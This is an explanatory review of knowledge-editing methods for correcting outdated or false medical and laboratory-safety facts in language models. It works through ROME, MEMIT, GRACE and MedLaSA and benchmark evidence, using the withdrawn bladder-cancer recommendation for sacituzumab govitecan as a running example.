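# Correcting Medical and Other Safety-Critical Errors in Language Models by Editing

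## What does it mean to edit a medical fact in a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). What it has learned about the world is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these stay fixed once training ends. When regulators withdraw a drug or professional societies revise a guideline, the model keeps giving the answer that was current in its training text. Retraining could correct this, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts one training run of the LLaMA model at 21 days on 2,048 processors and more than $2.4 million. Knowledge editing, a cheaper alternative, is any technique that changes a trained model's answer about a specific fact without retraining the whole model. A weight edit changes the parameters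 themselves, while retrieval-based editing stores the correction outside them and supplies it to the model when a matching question arrives.

Bladder cancer is a case where a correction matters. Sacituzumab govitecan is an antibody that carries an attached toxic drug to tumour cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it accelerated approval, which is provisional and based on early evidence, for urothelial cancer, the most common form of bladder cancer. Many European urologists follow the European Association of Urology (EAU) guideline, published in April 2024 as *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (Witjes, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024). According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 guideline recommended considering the drug, citing the accelerated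 approval and a 27% response rate in previously treated metastatic disease.

Then a randomised trial, TROPiCS-04, compared sacituzumab govitecan with chemotherapy of the physician's choice. The drug did not significantly improve overall survival or progression-free survival, as EAU notes in its list of changes, and the manufacturer withdrew the US indication for urothelial cancer. The next edition, *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (van der Heijden, Bruins and colleagues, March 2025), dropped the recommendations on the drug. It also added a recommendation on trastuzumab deruxtecan, a different drug of the same type, for tumours that overexpress the protein HER2. A model whose training text predates 2025 could easily still suggest the first drug and omit the second.

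### Facts as triples, layers as memories

To edit a fact, one first has to write it in a form that a computation can act on. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has the fact if it predicts the object. An edit replaces the old object with a new one. In this notation, the 2024 guideline's position is roughly (sacituzumab govitecan, is an option for, previously treated urothelial cancer).

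The next thing to settle is which parameters to change. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the feed-forward part as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

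FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

where x is the incoming vector, the rows of the matrix K are keys, the rows of V are values, and f is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The product xKᵀ scores how well the input matches each key. The layer's output is then the sum of the values, each weighted by its key's score.

The evidence for this reading came from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. The researchers sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, one key was activated by text ending in a time range, and another by text about television shows. In the upper layers, the values also tended to favour the words that came next in the text. A value's top word matched the word following the passage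 that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

But a layer combines many memories to make a prediction, rather than looking up a drug in a single one. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in the layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the key-value account as one interpretation of these layers, which seems the right level of confidence.

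Meng and Bau's group took a coarser view that suits editing better. They treat W, the second matrix of the feed-forward part, as one linear memory. The key scores at a token position together form a single key vector k, and W maps k to the layer's output, a single value vector v, so Wk = v.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses a procedure called causal tracing to find which layers matter when a model recalls a fact. The model first runs normally on a factual prompt, then runs again with enough random noise added to the subject's tokens that it loses the answer. The noisy run is then repeated, each time with one internal state restored to its clean value. If restoring a state brings back the right answer, that state probably carries the fact. Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average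 of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues built on this finding to develop Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which first computes two vectors and then changes one weight matrix in one middle layer.

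The key k₁ stands for the subject. ROME places 50 short random snippets of text in front of the subject's name, records the key vector at the name's last token each time, and averages. The value v₁ stands for the new fact. An optimiser searches for the vector that, put in place of the layer's output at that token, makes the model predict the new object. A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the subject keeps its general identity. With both vectors in hand, the edited matrix Ŵ follows from a formula:

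Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, with Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

W is the original matrix. The error, v₁ − Wk₁, is the difference between the desired value and the value the memory currently returns, and Λ is that error divided by a single number. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are here key vectors from ordinary text. It is a covariance matrix without the mean subtracted, and it shows which directions keys commonly point in. ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name. Ŵk₁ equals v₁ exactly, and among all matrices with that property, Ŵ disturbs the existing memories least, as measured by squared error over the keys in K.

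A two-dimensional example shows what this does. Let W be the identity matrix, so the memory returns every key unchanged, and let C be the identity as well. The key to edit is k₁ = (1, 0) and the new value is v₁ = (0, 1). The error is then (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so the update adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The resulting matrix Ŵ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it maps any key (x, y) to (0, x + y).

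| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar to it | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit succeeded and left the value for the key at right angles unchanged, but it also changed the value for the similar key. In general, the value for any key k changes by the error multiplied by (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁). When C is the identity and the keys have length one, that factor is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. Here it is 0.8, so the value for the similar key changed by four-fifths of the correction, even though the edit was not meant to change that fact.

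Using a realistic C helps, as intended, but it also causes damage elsewhere. Suppose the text sample contains the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and the similar key (0.8, 0.6) nine times. With that covariance, the similar key receives about 19% of the correction instead of 80%. But the output for the key (0, 1), which the edit previously left unchanged, now moves from (0, 1) to roughly (1.02, −0.02). The method reduces damage along directions that are common in its sample and shifts it towards rare ones. In two dimensions, the damage can't be shifted anywhere else. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so the trade-off is much milder, though it does not vanish.

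This matters in medicine because drugs come in families. Sacituzumab govitecan and trastuzumab deruxtecan are both antibody-drug conjugates and appear in similar sentences. Their names also end in the same letters, which could bring their keys closer still, since ROME takes the key at the name's last token. If the keys are close, an edit that removes the first drug would also shift the model's answers about the second, which the 2025 guideline had just added. None of the work on ROME measures how close these two keys are in any model, so this is only a risk to test for. Published neighbour tests suggest that a single edit has a modest effect on related subjects. On GPT-2 XL, the share of closely related subjects for which the model preferred the right answer fell from 78.1% to 75.4% after a ROME edit.

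The key also contains nothing about the relation, because ROME computes it from the subject alone. A correction meant for urothelial cancer is therefore active whenever the drug's name comes up, including in a question about breast cancer. Whether the edit changes the answer to that question depends on how the rest of the model processes the altered vector. The formula works the same way whether or not the new object is true, so it can also insert a false claim.

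### Other ways to store a correction

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which solves for many keys and values together and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). After 10,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits on zsRE, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

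*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint to this family of methods. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and projects each update onto their null space, the directions in which none of the keys has any component. In theory, this preserves the values of all those facts exactly, but few directions are perfectly empty, so the method also accepts nearly empty ones. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the original results and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 successive edits but declined after about 5,000. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and in the replication on Llama3-8B, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0% after 2,000 edits.

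LoRA, by contrast, is a method for ordinary further training. *LoRA* (2021) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices beside them, whose product is added to the layer's own matrix. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Training on batches of new facts in this way is called continual post-training. It accepts any text, not just triples, but it has no built-in term that protects what the model has learned about a neighbouring drug. MedLaSA, the medical editor in *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models* (2024), builds on similar adapters.

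GRACE and MedREK, a later editor for medicine, leave the model's weights unchanged and look up corrections instead. At one chosen layer, GRACE stores a key (the model's internal vector for the question it got wrong), a learned value that produces the right answer, and a radius. If a new question's vector falls within the radius of a stored key, GRACE substitutes the stored value; otherwise the model runs as before. In the two-dimensional example, the similar key lies 0.63 away from the edited one, so the edit leaks to it only if the radius is larger than that, in which case it receives the entire wrong value.

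### What counts as success

Studies of editing report several scores, whose names vary from paper to paper. The following five cover what a medical user would want to know.

| Measure | Definition | A test in the sacituzumab case |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | How often the edited model gives the target answer to the question used for the edit | Ask about the drug's guideline status in the exact words of the edit |
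| Paraphrase generality | How often it gives the target answer when the same question is reworded | Ask the same thing as a urologist might phrase it |
| Transfer | Whether the edited fact is used in different tasks, such as a new patient case, an explanation or a treatment recommendation | Describe a patient whose cancer grew after platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy, and ask what to give next |
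| Locality | Whether answers unrelated to the edit stay as they were | Ask about trastuzumab deruxtecan |
| Retention of edits | Whether earlier edits still hold after later ones | Repeat the first question after a thousand further edits |

Efficacy is the easiest of these to achieve and the least informative. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact test set from deliberately false facts, so that a model could not have already learned the target answers. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 100% on efficacy on this test, but the fine-tuned model gave the wrong answer for nearly 90% of the neighbouring subjects. ROME scored 99.9% on the same edits, and the edited model answered correctly for 78.9% of the neighbouring subjects, compared with 83.0% for the unedited model.

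The criterion for a successful edit also differs between tests. CounterFact requires only that the model assign the new object a higher probability than the old one, while zsRE requires the new object to be the model's top prediction. An edited model can therefore pass CounterFact even if its top prediction is some third answer. If the edit was meant to correct a drug recommendation, the patient could be given that third drug.

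A locality score depends heavily on which unrelated questions are used. zsRE draws them at random from a very large pool, and on GPT-2 XL every method scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model, including methods that seriously damaged neighbouring facts on CounterFact. Similarly, if a model still answered questions about things like the capital of Peru after an edit about a cancer drug, that would be little evidence that related medical facts were intact.

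Retention of edits is the measure that Hartvigsen and colleagues call the edit retention rate: after the whole sequence of edits, they go back and average the model's accuracy on all the earlier ones. With 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model, GRACE scored 0.96 and continual fine-tuning 0.82, while MEND, which uses a second network to predict weight changes, dropped to 0.27. (They also report a "test retention rate", which is a locality measure despite its name.)

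None of these general benchmarks really tests transfer. CounterFact comes closest. It measures how much the wording of freely generated text overlaps with reference texts about subjects that share the new object. A model could score well on this and still include the withdrawn drug in a treatment plan.

### When a recommendation disappears

The sacituzumab revision is a poor fit for the triple, even though its single drug, single disease and clear date make it look ideal for editing. The 2025 guideline removed an entry from a list without replacing it, so it supplies no new object. ROME searches for v₁ by raising the probability of a new object, and a MEMIT request must also contain one.

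It is hard to find a new object for the triple that states the change accurately. "Ineffective" overstates the evidence, because failing to beat chemotherapy in a trial is different from having no effect, and 27% of earlier patients did respond. "Contraindicated" would mean advising against the drug, whereas the 2025 text, as Huang and colleagues describe it, keeps the treatment history and only stops presenting the drug as a recommended option. Naming trastuzumab deruxtecan as the replacement would be worse, since that recommendation applies only to tumours that overexpress HER2 and the edit would extend it to all other patients. A triple also has no place for that condition, the year, the issuing body or the difference between "consider" and "give".

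The most defensible choice is probably a phrase such as "no longer recommended by the EAU". ROME can optimise for those words, but each edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An edit with the drug as subject corrects the answer to "what is the status of sacituzumab govitecan?". A clinician is more likely to start from the disease and ask what the options are after chemotherapy and immunotherapy have failed. Correcting that answer takes a second edit, with the cancer as subject and the drug as object, which again requires a replacement for the drug.

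That second question also has several correct answers. Meng and colleagues require that no two requests in a MEMIT batch share a subject and relation but differ in their object. This makes sense for a fact with one answer, such as the sport an athlete plays, but it rules out a list of treatment options, and the urologists deleted an item from such a list. Merely suppressing the old answer would not be safe either, because the model would then give its next most likely answer, which could be another outdated drug.

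LoRA training avoids part of this difficulty because it can use a plain sentence explaining that the guideline dropped the drug and why. GRACE does not, because it also needs a correct answer for each stored question. The same difficulty affects how training data is prepared. Huang and colleagues build their medical updates by taking current recommendations from US cancer guidelines, asking the model whether each is correct, and recording an update whenever the model rejects one. A model that accepts every current recommendation but also still accepts a deleted one would pass that check. The error would appear only if the model named the old drug as its alternative to a newer treatment.

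## Which dangerous false or outdated beliefs do models hold?

A model's belief here means the answer it tends to give. That answer can be wrong for four reasons. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have absorbed a popular misconception from its training text. It may give an answer that new evidence has since overturned, or it may apply a correct fact to the wrong patients. Editing a single fact suits some of these errors much better than others.

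| Error | Example | Could a single-fact edit fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Not knowing what an abbreviation in a hospital note means | Yes, if the term has one meaning |
| Misconception | Vaccines cause autism | Perhaps, if the model endorses the claim when asked directly |
| Superseded fact | An old cancer stage or first-choice drug | Yes, if one new answer has replaced the old one |
| Misapplied fact | Suggesting trastuzumab deruxtecan for a bladder cancer that does not overexpress HER2 | No, because the stored fact is already correct |

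### Gaps and myths

Hospital shorthand is useful for studying missing knowledge because researchers can count how often a term occurs in training text. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) asked models to explain 100 pieces of jargon from real discharge notes. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in their collection of notes, but in only about 12 documents in Dolma, a public training corpus of 4.5 terabytes. Models did better on jargon that was common in their training text. OLMo, which was trained on Dolma, got 54% of the terms right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96%.

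Editing suits this kind of error well because there is one subject, one object and no old answer to replace. Ambiguous abbreviations are harder to edit. "CA" can mean cancer or California, and a ROME key computed from the subject alone would be active for both meanings.

Jia and colleagues compiled 12 disputed claims and asked about each one both directly ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and with the claim assumed to be true ("How does X cause Y?"). They found that a "non-negligible" portion of documents in the training corpora supported such claims, which models could then repeat. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), current models endorsed myths about autism significantly more often than human respondents did. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) used 994 common myths about cancer to build 585 patient questions that each contain a false assumption. Models often left the assumption unchallenged,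 especially when the patient assumed a side effect was inevitable. The questions are deliberately adversarial, so they don't show how often an ordinary patient would get such an answer.

If a model correctly denies that vaccines cause autism but accepts the premise of a loaded question about how they do, it already has the right fact, and the fault lies in how it handles the question. If it also gets the direct question wrong, an edit might help, although "vaccines do not cause autism", like a deleted recommendation, gives the edit no new object to replace the old one.

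### Conclusions that changed

People usually edit medical models to correct outdated facts. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tried to measure how many such facts models still hold. They used reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that pools the studies on a medical question, states a conclusion, and often repeats the review when new evidence arrives. They collected 16,501 review abstracts published between 2000 and January 2024 and used GPT-4o mini to turn each one into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information.

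Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once and had changed its verdict on 512, or a third, of them. In 2011, for example, reviewers wanted better trials before judging whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and bacterial resistance increases. Two annotators, one a physician, checked all 512 changed verdicts by hand.

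Eight models then answered the questions from memory: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3, Mistral 24B, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, and two models with extra biomedical training, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral. On the 512 questions whose verdict had changed, they gave the outdated verdict between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. Vladika and colleagues describe this as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge across all models.

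The results are weaker than that description suggests. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time, and its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) against the latest verdicts would be about 33. The models scored between 26.0 and 35.3. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the latest verdicts better than the old ones. Because 237 of the 512 old verdicts were "not enough information", a model that was merely cautious would look outdated on nearly half the questions. The models may have had no firm belief, old or new, on many of those questions.

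The paper has better evidence that age matters. The average score of five models was lower on more recent questions, and it was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. Training cutoffs can't explain a decline that starts so early, because they were all in 2023, according to the researchers. How often a review is mentioned is a more likely cause. The titles of older reviews occur more often in Dolma, presumably because they have had longer to spread across the web. The researchers also read many of the models' explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. Adding the abstract of the top search result from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, raised F1 by 3.2 to 16.2 points in the five models they tried it on.

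### Which year's guideline?

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, give clearer evidence of outdated beliefs, because their test distinguishes outdated answers from ones that were never right. They assembled 3,411 guideline trajectories, each a series of versions of one organisation's guidance on one topic. A language model extracted differences between the newest version and earlier ones, and a second model checked them. This produced the 721 multiple-choice questions of TempoMed-Bench, each offering the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible distractors that match neither, and "I don't know".

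GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the two distractors together 2.9%. If its errors had been random, it would have chosen the distractors twice as often as the outdated option, but it chose them about a fifth as often. Part of that gap could be because a real former guideline is more convincing than an invented one, but the gap is hard to explain unless GPT-5 retained some of the old guidance. Smaller models made both kinds of error more often. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, chose the outdated option 27.1% of the time and a distractor 15.6%.

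Accuracy also declined gradually with the year of the newest guideline and did not drop sharply at a model's training cutoff, which agrees with the Cochrane results. A developer therefore can't find all the stale facts by listing guidelines that changed after the cutoff, because the model will have missed some older changes too.

The researchers then asked about the earlier guidelines by putting the earlier year in the question. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidance. In another test, they asked models whether they agreed with an old and a new statement for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right time in only 3.6% of cases. (The percentages fit a sample of 55, which would make that two cases.)

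The 2018 guideline is outdated for treating a patient today, but a doctor still needs it to judge a decision made in 2018. An ordinary weight edit would make that judgment harder, because it overwrites the old answer.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether search would help by giving GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to two agentic systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, in which the model selects what to look up.

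| Model | Search system | Accuracy on current guidance | Accuracy on earlier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Search changed the models' scores on current guidance by −3.15 to +5.6 points. The paper's abstract gives a wider range, −3.15% to 14.14%, because it includes a second task on earlier guidance, where the large gain occurred. Even without search, the models scored several points higher here than in the main test, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. In one failure the researchers examined, the model had found the correct guideline, but a web search had added documents that conflicted with it.

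### How a stale answer reaches a patient

Huang and colleagues describe three hypothetical scenarios, each based on real guideline versions, in which a model's outdated oncology knowledge could harm patients. None is a report of an injury to an actual patient.

A model may rely on outdated rules for staging cancer. Suppose a patient has a 3.5 cm lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, on the same side as the tumour. Under the rules in force through 2024, this was stage IIIA, and drug treatment followed by surgery was an expected option. The rules that took effect in January 2025 separate spread to one group of nodes from spread to several, and they put this patient in stage IIIB, which points towards chemotherapy and radiation without surgery. A model using the old rules could therefore recommend a chest operation that may not help.

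Another dangerous belief is a superseded treatment recommendation. For example, after surgery for follicular thyroid cancer, a patient may still have a tumour that is invading nearby organs and can't be removed. A model relying on the 2024 US guideline could suggest a whole-body scan with radioactive iodine and waiting for the result before choosing a treatment. The 2025 version added that immediate radiation or drug treatment may be most appropriate for such patients. Waiting for the scan could give the tumour time to reach the airway.

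An error is harder to notice when the model confidently justifies it with old evidence. In the sacituzumab case, an outdated model could cite the drug's real response rate but leave out the failed trial and the withdrawal. Everything in its explanation would once have been accurate, and a clinician who checked the cited figure would find it. The patient could then suffer severe diarrhoea or a dangerous fall in white blood cells from a drug with no confirmed survival benefit.

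None of the three would be easy to correct with a single-fact edit. The staging revision changes a rule, so each affected combination of tumour and nodes would need its own correction. The thyroid revision adds an exception for a subgroup, and radioactive iodine imaging remains part of the pathway. An edit that simply replaced "scan" with "treat" would wrongly apply the exception to patients outside that subgroup. Supplying the new text doesn't reliably prevent misapplication either. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* that models with the revised guideline in the prompt still got the patient group wrong or dropped a key condition.

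Tests also go out of date, which makes outdated beliefs harder to detect. Huang and colleagues had experts compare MedGUIDE, an older benchmark of clinical decisions, with current US guidelines. The guidelines still supported 92.2% of the liver cancer questions, but only 43.8% of those on non-small cell lung cancer, whose guideline goes through four to six versions a year. Every updated version of their main test model scored lower than the original on the lung cancer questions, so anyone who trusted the answer key would have concluded that the updates had failed.

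### Laboratories and chemicals

Wrong answers about laboratory safety can also injure people. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o did best on the text-only questions, with 86.55%. When models had to identify the hazards in a scenario, the top score was only 67.85%. It came from the smaller GPT-4o mini, partly because that model wrote longer lists. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o mini when the researchers fixed the number of hazards a model could name. The newest models in the study, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, date from early 2025, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

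One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows why such errors can be hard to edit. The model was asked which pair of chemicals is most likely to be more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects. The correct answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents, but GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride. It reasoned that two substances with similar toxic effects must reinforce each other, when their effects only add up. An edit could correct the answer for that pair, but the model would still have the faulty rule and could apply it to other pairs.

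Missing facts seem to be a bigger problem for small models. Giving Vicuna 13B general safety notes on each question's topic raised its accuracy by up to 22.78 percentage points, but such notes did little for the large commercial models and sometimes made them worse. The most common fault across all models was misjudged priorities, which no single subject-relation-object triple can express. For example, an answer might dwell on the risk of fire and overlook burns and toxic vapour.

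Zhou and colleagues tried several remedies, though not weight editing. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on parts of the benchmark improved its scores on the corresponding tests by 5 to 10%. Standard retrieval of safety documents lowered accuracy for most models, and the researchers suspect that the extra text, although accurate, distracted the models from the details of the question. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024) uses more than 30,000 entries to test how models handle chemical information and also concludes that they need better safeguards, but it offers no method of correction.

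No published work appears to have used knowledge editing to correct laboratory or chemical safety advice. The nearest is *MolEdit*, in which Lei, He and colleagues (2025) edit models that translate between a molecule's structure and a written description of it. They were motivated partly by safety, since early entries in Tox21, a toxicity dataset, labelled several toxic molecules as non-toxic. They also warn that editing one molecule might alter the model's description of a similar one. For example, the anti-inflammatory celecoxib and the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole share a chemical group but differ in toxicity. To limit this, MolEdit activates its added parameters only when an input closely matches a stored edit.

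MolEdit scored up to 18.8% higher than earlier editors on reliability, its measure of successful edits. For descriptions, reliability measures similarity to a reference text. A description whose only error was saying "non-toxic" instead of "toxic" could still score well, so the result is weak evidence that an edit would correct a safety warning.

Poisoning and first aid need separate tests. LabSafety Bench includes questions on emergency response in a laboratory, but a good score on the benchmark would not show that a model can safely advise a parent whose child has swallowed bleach.

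## How do editing methods built for medicine work?

Researchers developed ROME and MEMIT on general facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. Medical facts resemble one another so closely that correcting one can easily affect similar ones. Two later editors for medical models, MedLaSA (2024) and MedREK (2025), try to prevent this. MedLaSA adds small trained matrices to the model and varies their strength from one question to the next. MedREK leaves the model's weights unchanged and looks up stored corrections.

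### MedLaSA: a different strength for each question

*Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models* introduces MedLaSA, which uses the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues devised for ROME. They used tracing to find a region of layers that suited facts in general, whereas MedLaSA traces each question separately and keeps the results for all layers. For the question "What diseases can amoxicillin treat?", a clean run gives the normal probability of the answer, "tonsillitis". A corrupted run lowers that probability by adding noise to the vectors for "amoxicillin". Each restored run then puts back one clean vector, for one token in one layer, to measure how much of the probability returns.

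The results of the restored runs fill the impact matrix M, which has one row per token and one column per layer. A high entry means restoring the vector at that token and layer brought back much of the answer. MedLaSA adds up the rows for the subject's tokens to get one number per layer, then rescales these numbers so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It multiplies each rescaled number by a constant α₀ to get that layer's scale, αˡ.

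Each layer also gets a rank, rˡ, which sets how many trainable numbers its adapter has. The calculation is similar, except that it sums the impacts over all the facts in the dataset and rounds the result up. The rank is therefore the same for every question, while the scale changes. The adapted layer computes

hˡ = W₀ˡx + (αˡ / rˡ) BˡAˡx

where x is the input to the layer's weight matrix W₀, hˡ is the output, and A and B are the pair of small matrices familiar from LoRA. If α and r were the same in every layer and for every question, this would be ordinary LoRA.

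Suppose a model has three layers, and the question behind an edit has impacts of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Rescaling turns these into 0, 1 and 1/3. With α₀ = 24, the value that gave the researchers the best balance, the scales are 0, 24 and 8, so most of the correction should end up in the second layer. An unrelated question with impacts of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35 has scales of 0, 4.8 and 24. Compared with during the edit, the second adapter acts at a fifth of the strength, but the third acts at three times the strength, which amplifies whatever it learned, so the scaling can reduce leakage without eliminating it.

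Similar questions should receive similar scales because they ask the model to recall the same fact. If a reworded question about amoxicillin depends on the same layers as the original, the adapters act on it at the strength they had in training, and the correction applies to it too. In the researchers' example traces, an edited question and its rewording both depended mainly on layers 5 to 10, and an unrelated question depended mainly on layers 15 to 20. This case study doesn't show how often unrelated questions depend on such clearly different layers.

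### What has to happen when a user asks something

The method must compute separate scales for each new question before the model can answer it. For a model with 32 layers and a drug name of four tokens, this takes 128 restored runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs.

Tracing measures the probability of a particular answer, and a new question comes without one. This is a bigger problem than the computation tracing requires. A system could trace the unedited model's answer, but if the question is about a corrected fact, that is the answer the edit should replace. The resulting profile may not match the one used in training.

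MedLaSA's evaluation avoids this by tracing the reworded and unrelated test questions in advance, then looking up each question's scales by its exact text, as Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *MedREK*. They call this a "critical design flaw" because real users ask questions that nobody has traced. The criticism seems right, so MedLaSA's published scores for paraphrase generality and locality measure an editor that had access to the test questions.

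### MedCF and its false targets

The same researchers built MedCF (Medical Counter Fact) to test their editor. They started from the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph, a network of triples that link drugs, diseases, symptoms, side effects and biological processes. One triple, for the malaria drug primaquine, is (primaquine, side effect, nausea). They turned its subject and relation into a question, "What side effect is caused by Primaquine?", and replaced the answer with an entity drawn at random from the graph. Here they drew "Stinging", so the edit succeeds if the model now names stinging as the side effect.

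MedCF covers 17 types of relation and has 2,407 training, 817 validation and 801 test entries. ChatGPT wrote one question template and one rewording for each relation, which left only 34 texts to check. The paraphrase test is therefore narrow, since it uses only one fixed rewording per relation, such as "What adverse effect is attributed to Primaquine?"

The locality tests are more demanding than those in most general benchmarks. They cover other subjects that share the original answer, other facts about the same subject, facts in a similar position in the graph, and facts with similar wording. An answer counts as preserved if it matches the model's answer before the edit, whether or not that answer was correct.

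The researchers edited one fact at a time in two medical models, ChatDoctor-7B and Meditron-7B. These are the results for Meditron:

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase generality | Locality, same subject | Locality, mean of the other three tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 22.9 | 22.9 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 47.2 |
| ROME | 72.7 | 72.9 | 61.8 | 89.9 | 77.8 |
| MEMIT | 83.1 | 83.2 | 62.6 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
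| LoRA | 72.2 | 71.8 | 91.1 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| MedLaSA | 72.4 | 71.1 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 83.4 |

(The overall score gives equal weight to successful editing and locality.)

MEMIT was better at making the edits, by about 11 points, and scored slightly higher overall. On ChatDoctor the two editors nearly tied, at 83.54 for MEMIT and 83.56 for MedLaSA. MedLaSA's main advantage was locality, especially on other facts about the same subject. ROME and MEMIT did badly on those facts, as one would expect, since their keys contain only the subject. Correcting a fact about a drug's side effects could therefore change the model's answers about that drug's interactions.

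MedLaSA had a smaller advantage over plain LoRA. Tracing and scaling raised the overall score by only 1.35 points on ChatDoctor and 1.52 on Meditron. Locality improved by about three points, while efficacy barely changed. Scaling helped more on MedFE, a companion test set with long explanations as targets. For single facts, plain LoRA came close to MedLaSA's score without tracing or using the test questions.

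These percentages are the average share of target tokens that the model's output matched, not the share of edits that worked. A model that answered "trastuzumab emtansine" when the target was "trastuzumab deruxtecan" would get partial credit even though it named a different drug. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge in *More Edits, More Stable* that token matching may not fully capture whether an edit has taken effect.

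### Stored facts that look alike

Retrieval-based editing avoids the side effects of changing parameters, but it has to find the right correction. RECIPE, a general-purpose editor from 2024, stores each correction as a short series of vectors and places the matching one before the user's question. When Xia and colleagues tried it on medical facts, it often retrieved the wrong entry. For example, for the question "Which drug is involved in a drug-drug interaction with Clofedanol?", RECIPE retrieved the entry for the same question about camostat, with the answer "Ozanezumab". Clofedanol is a cough medicine and camostat treats pancreatitis, so an interaction recorded for one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

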